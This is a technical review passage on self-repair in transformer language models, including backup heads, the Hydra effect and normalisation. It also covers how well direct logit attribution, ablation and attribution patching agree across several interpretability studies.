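In the gift sentences, three name mover heads account for most of the direct contribution to the right name in GPT-2 small's output. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads changed in response. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors, and the researchers named a group of them "backup name mover heads". The two heads that normally reduce the logit difference reduced it less, and one of them, L10H7, began to increase it.

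In self-repair, later components change in ways that make up for part of what an ablation removed. This is a common reason why removing a component with a large direct contribution has little effect. Removal measures the component's total effect, which includes those later changes.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures both the effect of removing the name movers and the response of the backup heads, using different prompts and a different replacement value. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

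### Layers that compensate for each other

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that the problem extends beyond one small model and one kind of sentence. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. For each layer, they compared the layer's direct contribution to the top prediction's logit with how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts.

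For most layers and prompts, removing a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution, even though the effect should be at least as large because removal also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in late layers, which have few layers after them to respond. Removing early layers, however, had large effects even though they contributed almost nothing directly.

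To find out why ablating a layer did less damage than its direct contribution suggested, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's direct contribution after each ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than it had in the normal run. They named this response the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The other later attention layers hardly changed, but many MLP layers that had been lowering the top prediction's logit now lowered it less.

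They describe the two responses with a toy model in which the output is *x* + *f*. The first component, *x*, normally passes on an input *u*, and *f* is a later component. Under erasure, *f* is always −*x*. Under backup, *f* is 0 as long as *x* equals *u*, and otherwise supplies *u* itself. If *u* is 2, the results are:

| | Normal run | *x* set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
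| Backup | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

In both cases *x* contributes 2 directly, and removing it leaves the output unchanged. Under erasure, a later component cancels *x*'s contribution in the normal run, whereas under backup the contribution affects the output and a later component replaces it only if *x* is removed. Ablation can't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher has to look at what the later component does in the normal run.

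Compensation in the real model was only partial. McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in later layers' contributions and compared the sum with the ablated layer's own contribution. The linear relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 1 logit directly would lower the final logit by only about 0.3. Compensation for earlier layers came mainly from attention layers, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLP layers that had stopped erasing.

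Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla-type model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward a model for working without them.

### Single heads on ordinary text

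Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads on a broad sample of text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A value of 0.5 would mean complete repair, and a higher value would mean that removing the head raised the logit. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the value is negative. Rushing and Nanda don't count this as repair, because later components then contribute less to the logit than they did with the head in place.

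"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured every attention head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of the Pile, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Removing many of the heads this way hurt the model's predictions less than their direct effects suggested. The same pattern appeared in later layers of other models when only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect were considered. Self-repair therefore occurs on ordinary text as well as template sentences, and when single heads are removed as well as whole layers.

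However, the amount of self-repair varied widely around this average. For the same head, later components restored almost none of the direct effect on some tokens and more than all of it on others. Head L20H14 in Pythia-410M had sizeable direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to the change in the logit when the researchers removed the head. A researcher therefore can't correct ablation results by assuming that, say, 70% of every loss has been repaired.

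Rushing and Nanda think this does limited harm to the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if repair hides part of their effect. The risk of error is greater for components near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit and for comparisons between heads, because one head may seem less important than another only because later components restore more of its effect.

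### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair involves no other component at all. Pythia models run the attention heads and the MLP layer of each layer side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for those heads too. If the normalisation scale is *S* in the normal run and *S*′ after the ablation, then for a head in the last layer

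change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so *S*/*S*′ is above 1 and the first term amplifies what the other components wrote. For example, if the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. It falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, so the 2% change in scale has repaired 0.19 of the head's direct effect.

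The replacement value affects how often this happens. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio was above 1 on 90.66% of tokens with resampled values, 98.75% with means and 100% with zeros. For another head in that model's last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation scale at its original value.

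They estimate that normalisation repairs around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as rough. They used only the top 2% of tokens for each head and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because the raw percentages were too extreme to average. The paper sometimes describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, but the calculation divides by the head's direct effect.

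Neurons that erase are another source of repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair in the final MLP layer. In Llama-7B, the leading neuron out of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the leading neurons vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. It would therefore be unwise to call a neuron a "repair neuron" based on one prompt.

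Attention heads can also repair in more than one way. In the gift sentences, reduced copy suppression by L10H7 and L11H10 accounts for 39% of the self-repair among later heads, according to McDougall and colleagues. They found that backup heads respond differently to the name movers:

| | When name movers promote a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing head | It attends to the name more | It lowers the name's logit |
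| Backup head | It attends to the name less | It raises the name's logit |

Removing the name movers therefore makes suppressing heads subtract less and backup heads add more. The two kinds of heads also responded differently when the researchers edited the signal they received. Removing the part that directly predicts the right name had little effect on most backup heads, so those heads must respond mainly to something else in the name movers' output.

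"Backup" is also a poor description of what these heads do in general. Rushing and Nanda report that on broader text, these heads sometimes move names without any ablation. The backup heads also begin moving names in the gift sentences if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. They seem to be able to move names, but do little of it when earlier heads have already done so.

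Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the repair on the gift sentences into three parts. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and used the equation

fall in logit difference = lost direct contribution − release − backup − normalisation

Release is the reduction in copy suppression, and backup is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits, of which backup supplied 0.51 and release 0.32. That leaves about 0.14, roughly a seventh, for normalisation.

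The balance changed with model size. The table compares two Pythia models after ablations that removed the same direct contribution.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Fall in the logit difference | about −0.05 | about 0.38 |
| Copy suppression in the normal run | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

The smaller model slightly over-repaired the damage, while the larger one restored only about a quarter of it, partly because it had less suppression to release. Its backup heads were still active, though. In a related experiment with a larger deficit, the attention heads outside the removed and suppressing groups restored a net of only 0.07 logits, yet preventing selected backup heads from responding increased the damage by about 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may cancel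 much of the backup, but they didn't test this.

These results show that a researcher can't measure repair in a small model and apply the same correction to a larger one from the same family. They come from one task built on templates, so they don't establish that large models repair less in general.

### Opposition that was there all along

McGrath and colleagues' toy backup component acts only when something has gone wrong. Ablations never occur in a trained model's normal use, so it is odd that the model should have such components. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that trained models mostly don't have them. In their account, later components oppose an earlier one in every normal run, and ablating the earlier one only stops that opposition.

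An ordinary ablation can't show whether a component switches on after damage or responds gradually, because it tests the model only with the earlier component present and with it removed, and the two kinds of response can look identical at those two points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the earlier component's signal in steps. They used pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true or false, and asked the model for a verdict. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons that together carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

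They express any value inserted into a core neuron as a dose. With the midpoint taken halfway between the neuron's values on the two statements, their definition is equivalent to

dose = (inserted value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

A dose of +1 is the normal run. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value from the opposite statement. Common ablations land at different doses on different pairs. Suppose the average activation over the whole dataset is 4:

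| Normal value | Value on the partner statement | Dose from the mean | Dose from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 | −9 |

Mean ablation removes the signal on the first pair but reverses it on the second, where zero ablation pushes the neuron far beyond any value it takes on either statement. These differences may explain some of the noise in ablation results. In GPT-2 small, replacing name mover L9H6 with its mean gave a median dose of about 0, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the prompt pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9.

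At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit supported the right verdict. (A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP layer.) They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right verdict fell. This is the unit's effect *E*, and it is negative if the unit opposes the right verdict. Their proposed law is

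*E* = own + γ × dose

"Own" is the part of the unit's effect that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the signal changes the effect. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have own = −0.1 and γ = −0.4.

| Dose | State of the core | Effect of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 |
| +½ | Signal halved | −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 |
| 0 | Signal removed | −0.1 |
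| −1 | Signal reversed | −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3 |

According to the law, the core's signal lowers the neuron's effect by 0.4 in the normal run, and an ablation at dose 0 removes that reduction. Someone who compared only these two runs would see the effect rise by 0.4 and might conclude that the neuron had reacted to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

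A counterweight can still support the right answer overall. With own = +0.3 and γ = −0.1, the unit's effect is +0.2 in the normal run and +0.3 once the signal is removed. A backup head could work this way, helping a little in normal runs and more after an ablation, without any mechanism for detecting the ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in the four models and found 68 with a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and checked them at +½ and −½, where the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. γ also tended to be larger in magnitude for units whose input weights aligned more closely with what the core writes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. This supports the idea that the relationship exists before any ablation.

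They repeated the test on the gift sentences in GPT-2 small, changing name movers L9H6 and L9H9. Ten heads from the known circuit are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights. L10H7 had the largest coupling (γ = −0.89), about seven times the next largest. Five of the other six were backup heads. One exception to the law, L11H10, responded along a curve, apparently because it also received the signal through L10H7. When the researchers changed L10H7 along with the two name movers, L11H10's response became nearly straight.

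The evidence that repair is gradual is stronger than the evidence that it is linear. The two test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a curve through the same points predicted the responses to them better than the line did. Beyond a full reversal, the response levels off and the line no longer fits. Each point is an average over several hundred pairs, so units that switch on abruptly at different doses on different statements could produce a fairly smooth average. Plotting the response for single pairs would help rule this out.

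The evidence is also narrow, because the main experiments concern one true-or-false task and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. We therefore can't assume that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is typical of a whole model. Components that fit the same formula can also work in different ways. In GPT-2 small, suppressing heads and backup heads both have negative values of γ, but after an ablation the suppressing heads attend less to the right name and the backup heads attend more. The law explains how a component's response varies with the signal but not how the component produces that response, although Ahmad and colleagues present the law as a single explanation of self-repair.

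Their result on normalisation looks like a contradiction of the earlier 30%. In the three models they checked, normalisation could account for at most 4.5% of the change in the example neurons. But the two figures measure different things:

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Around 30% | At most 4.5% |
| Share of what | The removed head's direct effect | The change in a later neuron's effect |
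| Text | Tokens from the Pile | True-or-false statements |
| Intervention | Output from unrelated text | Value moved towards or past the opposite statement's |

The difference between the interventions matters because deleting a component tends to shrink the residual stream, while inserting an opposite signal need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that experiments that delete a component still need to control for normalisation.

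### Removing a component together with its backups

If later components hide the effect of an ablation, a researcher can remove them as well, but they are hard to find. Removing a fully dormant backup from the normal model has no effect, so tests on single components can't distinguish it from a component that does nothing.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes a score for this. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers, and then removes each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once from the model without the primary set:

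score = size of the head's effect without the primary set − size of its effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's normal probability and averaged over prompts. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. The score needs both measurements, as an invented example shows.

| Head | Effect in the intact model | Effect without the primary set | Score |
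|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head that always matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying the backup head requires both columns, because the first doesn't distinguish it from the irrelevant head and the second doesn't distinguish it from the head that always matters. The method takes 284 runs per prompt for the 141 heads left in GPT-2 small, far fewer than testing every pair.

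On the gift sentences, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best standard attribution score computed from the intact model reached 66.5%, and the effect without the primary set, used alone, reached 75.8%. Selecting heads that are active together in the intact model reached 93%, but removing those heads reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups much less closely than removing the heads chosen by the score. To test whether any similar damage would reveal the same heads, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did about as much harm. The score then ranked backups above other heads only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Freezing normalisation raised the main result from 94.1% to 98.3%, so changes of scale were adding noise to the ranking, not producing it.

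A head with a high score matters more after the ablation, but it may not repair the behaviour in question. To test this, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied widely. This test is useful for any suspected backup because it blocks the head's response without deleting its normal contribution.

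They also tested whether adding the top-scoring heads makes a circuit respond to the loss of its name movers as the full model does. The gap between the two responses fell from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding heads chosen by their effect without the primary set reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but removing those heads disturbed predictions on unrelated text more than three times as much as removing the top-scoring heads, so they seem to include generally important heads as well as backups.

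The method is less convincing beyond this well-studied circuit. In 12 further tests covering four mechanisms, the scores had a positive rank correlation with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, adding the top-scoring induction heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five. The score is therefore best used to choose candidates for direct tests.

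When the right and wrong answers are known, a simpler alternative is to remove the primary component, recompute every later head's direct contribution and look for the largest increases. On the gift sentences, this method ranked backup heads above other heads 97.1% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since Wang and colleagues originally found the backup heads in much the same way.

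The group to remove should include suspected backups but not components that oppose the primary one, because removing opposing components together cancels their effects, as it did for Wang's writers and cancellers. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reproduces the backup effect by removing whole groups of heads, and it also gives an example of this cancellation from the gift sentences. Replacing the two suppressing heads with their means changed the model's preference between the names by 2.27, but replacing them together with the three name movers changed it by only 0.14.

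## How often the two kinds of measure agree

Few studies have applied both kinds of measure to the same components and compared the results. Some test whether a component's direct contribution predicts the effect of intervening on it. Others test whether attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients, matches the actual effect. Agreement in the second comparison doesn't imply agreement in the first, because attribution patching includes a component's influence through later components, which direct contribution leaves out.

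For direct contribution, *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tests two reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during its training. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tests sets of heads in Pythia-410M on artificial prompts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* covers heads that retrieve a fact from a long text. For attribution patching, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studies two models that control robots, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) covers 14 combinations of model and task.

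| Measures compared | Model | Components | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution and patching (Nadaf) | Skywork, a reward model | 64 attention and MLP layers | One pair of responses in each of three categories | Rank correlations of −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067 (mean −0.256) |
| Same | ArmoRM, a reward model | Same | Same | Rank correlations of −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075 (mean −0.027) |
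| Direct contribution and patching (*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*) | Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B | Single heads | Long texts that contain one relevant fact | 2 and 3 heads shared between the two top tens |
| Direct contribution and ablation (Li and colleagues) | Pythia-410M | Sets of heads | 500 sets for each of four kinds of prompt | Correlations of 0.841 to 0.923 |
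| Direct contribution and patching (Li and colleagues) | Same | Same | Same | Correlations of 0.755 to 0.884 |
| Attribution patching and activation patching (Wulff and Cangelosi) | GR00T N1.7 | Attention outputs in selected layers | Estimates from 10,000 recorded robot steps | Correlation of 0.946 |
| Same | π0.5 | Same | Same | Correlation of 0.089 |
| Attribution patching and activation patching (Zhang and Wang) | Models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters | Mainly heads | 35 to 280 prompts for each model and task | Average errors of 7.4 to 68.7% on the five most important components |

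A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means components that score high on one measure tend to score low on the other. A rank correlation uses only the order of the components.

### Direct contribution and the effect of an intervention

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. This score takes the place of a token's logit, so each component's direct contribution is a share of the score. Both models that Nadaf tested have 32 layers, each with one attention component and one MLP component, for a total of 64 components. For the first pair of responses in each of three categories (helpfulness, correctness and safety), Nadaf ran the model on the better response, replaced one component's output with its output on the worse response, and recorded the change in score.

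On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLP layers made the largest direct contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching late MLP layers had almost no effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP layer (30.31), the second MLP layer (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). Three of the six correlations in the two models were clearly different from zero, all of them negative.

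Nadaf suggests that other routes through the model compensate when a late MLP layer changes. That can't explain the result for the last MLP layer, because only the final normalisation comes after it. If the 5.60 points are the layer's contribution to one response, the layer may contribute about as much to the other, in which case swapping the two outputs would change little. The two measures also cover different positions, since Nadaf read contributions at the last token but patched every token.

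The early effects are also suspiciously large. In this category, the scores of the better and worse responses differed by 6.4 points on average, so a patch that carried over only what made one response worse should change the score by about that much. A 30-point change looks more like damage from giving later layers a mixture of two texts.

The two lists also rest on different amounts of evidence. The last MLP layer was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of these categories in both models, but the patching results come from one pair per category. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42 but the rank correlation was only +0.125, because a few extreme components dominated the ordinary correlation. These results are a good reason not to substitute one ranking for the other in a reward model, but they are too few to establish that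 the two rankings tend to oppose each other.

Direct contribution can still find heads on which a behaviour depends. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, the prompts place one fact in a long text and ask a question that the model can't answer by matching words. The researchers split each head's direct contribution to the right answer by the token it came from, and calculated

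score = contribution from the fact − (length of the fact / length of the rest) × contribution from the rest

They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with averages, so that where a head attended no longer depended on the question. Disabling 50 of these heads lowered the overlap between Qwen3-8B's answers and the reference answers from 0.401 to 0.000, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best of the established attention-based methods left the overlap at 0.292, and disabling random heads never took it below 0.358. Recall of well-known facts and performance on simple arithmetic stayed near their original levels.

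Removing heads that write the answer could be expected to weaken the answer, so the researchers also disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as supporting the answer mainly from other parts of the text. Performance hardly changed. This control is imperfect because a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the right answer's logit when it reads the fact, and removing such a head should help the model.

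Although the heads succeeded as a group, their scores agreed poorly with the results of patching one head at a time, as the table shows. An overlap of two or three heads out of ten is far more than chance would produce in models with hundreds of heads, but relying on the scores would mislead someone looking for the single most important head. The paper therefore treats its top heads as important together, without claiming that each matters alone. Even the group result was weaker in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads chosen by direct contribution left an overlap of 0.369, compared with 0.118 for 20 heads chosen only by their attention to the fact.

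Li and colleagues found the closest agreement, in an experiment that matched the two measures unusually well. Each prompt contains 200 letters, all B or C, followed by 50 As and a request for one of two unrelated words. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the logit difference between the two words, and the researchers call this change the count effect. For a set of heads, they compared

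- the sum of the changes in the heads' direct contributions when the number of Bs rises
- the part of the count effect that disappears when they set all those heads' outputs to zero.

For instance, if the count effect is 2 and the heads' contributions change by 1.5 in total, direct contribution predicts that ablating the heads will leave an effect of 0.5. Both measures used the same prompts, the same pair of words and the same final token position. The researchers also patched in average outputs from the opposite count, which gave slightly lower correlations.

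The summed contribution and the intervention can provably differ only by the part of the result that comes from normalisation and from later components changing their outputs. This identifies the source of any error but doesn't guarantee the error is small. The high correlations suggest it was modest on these prompts. Sets of heads are an easier test than single heads, though, because errors can average out in a sum. If the sets vary in size, larger ones will also tend to score higher on both measures, which would raise the correlation.

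In a more practical test, Li and colleagues selected sets of heads by different methods and intervened on each set as a whole. They scored each set on how much of the count effect disappeared when they removed it and how closely patching it reproduced the effect, with a maximum combined score of 2. In all four kinds of prompt, sets chosen by direct contribution scored higher than sets chosen by patching heads one at a time, by 0.015 to 0.091. The comparison somewhat favours direct contribution, because the patching method could choose only from the 192 heads with the largest direct contributions, half of the model's total.

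Ranking components by separate interventions doesn't guarantee a good circuit. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that reads numerical data and writes a formula to fit them. They patched out one component at a time and ranked the components by the change in the logit of the correct operator, such as sine. Then they started from a fully patched model and restored the components in that order. When they used average values as patches, restoring the first 50 components did not improve performance, and the model needed almost every component to recover. A search that evaluated whole sets of components had found a circuit of 57 for sine.

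Van Breda and Acar call the one-at-a-time ranking "direct logit attribution", but it comes from interventions, so it isn't direct logit attribution in the usual sense. Their result therefore doesn't count against reading contributions from the residual stream. One would expect this result if many components work like the "and" circuit, in which restoring one part has no effect until the other part is also restored.

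Some disagreements may come from coding errors. An attention layer usually returns one vector in which an output matrix has already mixed the heads' outputs. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that set a slice of this mixed vector to zero as if the slice belonged to one head. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the resulting scores correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two sets of five top-scoring heads did not overlap.

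If a researcher sets a component's output to zero while holding every other component and the final scale at their original values, the logit must fall by exactly the component's direct contribution. This follows from the definition of direct effect, so a mismatch means that at least one of the two calculations is wrong.

### Gradient estimates and the patching they imitate

Wulff and Cangelosi studied two robot models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then restored the attention output of one layer at a time from the original run and measured how much the error of the predicted movement changed.

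Attribution patching predicted these effects very well in GR00T, but its predictions had no significant correlation with them in π0.5. Validating the method on GR00T would therefore not have revealed that it fails on π0.5. For reversed directions in four layers of π0.5, it predicted effects close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effects were strongly negative. Leaving out reversed directions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251, so they account for only part of the failure. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the method worked in only one of them.

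Zhang and Wang examined where such errors come from by measuring curvature, meaning how far the output's rate of change departs from the constant rate that attribution patching assumes. Most of the curvature came from the network's response after the component rather than from the component itself. The full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for only the component's curvature gave errors above 750%.

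Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. If *d* is the change in the component's output and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, then

corrected estimate = first estimate + ½ × *d* · (*H* × *d*)

This takes one more backward pass. In the earlier example with *M* = 4*a* − *a*², raising *a* from 0 to 2 gave an estimate of 8, although the true effect is 4. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4, which brings the estimate to 4. When *a* falls from 2 to 0, the first estimate is 0, and the same correction brings it to the true effect of −4.

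A large correction relative to the first estimate is also a warning sign. In the first case, the ratio is 4 / 8 = 0.5. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The ratio is therefore more useful for choosing which components to check than for deciding which estimates are wrong.

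For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path from the old value to the new one into several steps and correct each one. The table shows some of their results on the gift sentences and on factual prompts. Each number is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model and prompts | No correction | One step | Five steps |
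|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gift sentences | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gift sentences | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, gift sentences | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works very well in the first two rows. In the third, the components' outputs change so much that a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On facts, even five steps remove little of the error.

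Integrated gradients with ten steps left an error of 63.9% on facts in Pythia-410M, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, so it is odd that their errors are so similar and so large. The path may be too irregular for five or ten steps to be enough, or the estimate and the patch may differ in some way that neither method corrects.

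An approximation can get the sizes of effects wrong and still rank components in roughly the right order. Across the models and tasks for which Zhang and Wang report it, the Kendall rank correlation between attribution patching and exact patching ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. If there are no ties, the two methods put 68% to 86% of pairs of heads in the same order. On the gift sentences in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads, and the corrected version recovered all of them.

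An individual head's rank can still differ widely between the two methods. L4H11, a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens, ranked 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, and the correction raised it to 12th. Its warning score was 1.32, so a researcher using the cut-off of 0.3 would have known to check it.

Averaging over many prompts doesn't necessarily remove these errors. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that a component's errors often have the same sign on different prompts for the same task, so they don't cancel out in its average score. A larger sample then makes the average more precise without making it more accurate. The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In one example from GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

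The same regularity makes the errors easier to correct. The researchers measured some effects exactly on a separate set of prompts, calculated each component's average error, and added it to the component's average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this removed 75 to 79% of the error in the averages. Averaging the exact measurements alone was 6 to 15 times worse, because there were too few of them. The correction has to be calculated on the same task, and the exact measurements take so much computation that it is worthwhile only when used on at least a few thousand prompts.

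### Conditions that favour agreement

Four conditions might make the two kinds of measure agree more closely: the component is close to the output, the change to it is small, later components compensate little for that change, and both measures use the same inputs and positions.

Fewer later components can respond to a change in a component near the output, so the two kinds of measure should agree better there, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' comparison of layers. Interventions also often give high ranks to early components that direct contribution would rank low. Four of the five heads with the largest effects in Huang's correct ablation were in the first two layers of GPT-2 small. But the measures can disagree even about late components. In Qwen3-8B, the top ten retrieval heads by direct contribution and the top ten by patching were mostly in late layers, yet the two lists contained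 mostly different heads.

It is unclear how the accuracy of attribution patching depends on a layer's position. On the gift sentences in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found the least reliable estimates in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain many of the heads that perform the task. If distance from the output were the main cause of error, the estimates should have been worst in the earliest layers. Wulff and Cangelosi say in one place that the errors in π0.5 are worst in the early layers, and in another that they grow towards the later layers.

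Attribution patching is more accurate for small changes because its error grows faster than its estimate. Doubling the change doubles the first estimate but quadruples the leading error, and it can multiply the error that remains after one correction by eight. The one-step correction failed in Pythia-410M, as this scaling predicts. The comparison between tasks is harder to interpret. Errors were 15 to 22% on the gift sentences, where the two prompts differed in a name, and 42 to 69% on factual prompts, where the researchers replaced a word with a random token. They also used random tokens in a number-comparison task, but errors there ranged from 7 to 44%, so the task must matter as well as the kind of replacement.

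Making a change to a component smaller doesn't bring its direct contribution proportionally closer to its total effect. In the earlier example where component B cancels half of what A adds, halving A's signal halves both, so A's direct contribution is still twice its total effect.

Compensation should affect agreement most when the aggregate measure is direct contribution, and the experiments on self-repair support this. The new comparisons didn't measure compensation separately, so they can't show how much of the disagreement it explains. For example, several of the first-layer heads selected by direct contribution in Gemma-3-12B had little effect when patched one at a time. Either erasure or backup could explain this.

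Matching the inputs, positions and output measures removes one source of disagreement and makes a comparison much easier to interpret, but it doesn't ensure that the two kinds of measure agree. Li and colleagues matched all three and found high correlations, while Nadaf used different positions and found no clearly positive correlations. Their experiments also differed in models and components, so the results only suggest that matching increases agreement. Wulff and Cangelosi used the same procedure for two robot models and found almost perfect agreement in one and none in the other.

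### Agreement and ordinary text

The prompts in these comparisons contained pairs of responses, sequences of letters, facts placed in long documents, robot instructions or short templates, rather than ordinary text. When two measures agree on such prompts, a researcher can be more confident about what the component does on them, but not necessarily on ordinary text, because anything unusual about the prompts can affect both measures.

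Both kinds of measure show that attention head L10H7 in GPT-2 small makes the right name less likely on the gift sentences. On web text, however, the head improves predictions on average.

Li and colleagues tested whether their heads matter beyond the letter sequences. They chose eight heads using only those sequences, with "yes" and "no" as the two answers. They then removed these heads and had the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and judge which of two states had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for eight heads chosen on similar reports. The heads therefore matter for the new task, but less than heads chosen for it. The experiment doesn't show whether they help to count evidence or only to produce "yes" and "no".

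Changing only the answer words had a larger effect. In a separate test, the researchers kept the selected heads fixed and measured their influence on 256 pairs of answer words for each of the four kinds of prompt. The heads met the researchers' thresholds for both removing and reproducing the count effect in 6% of these cases. They may have had a weaker influence in many of the other cases.

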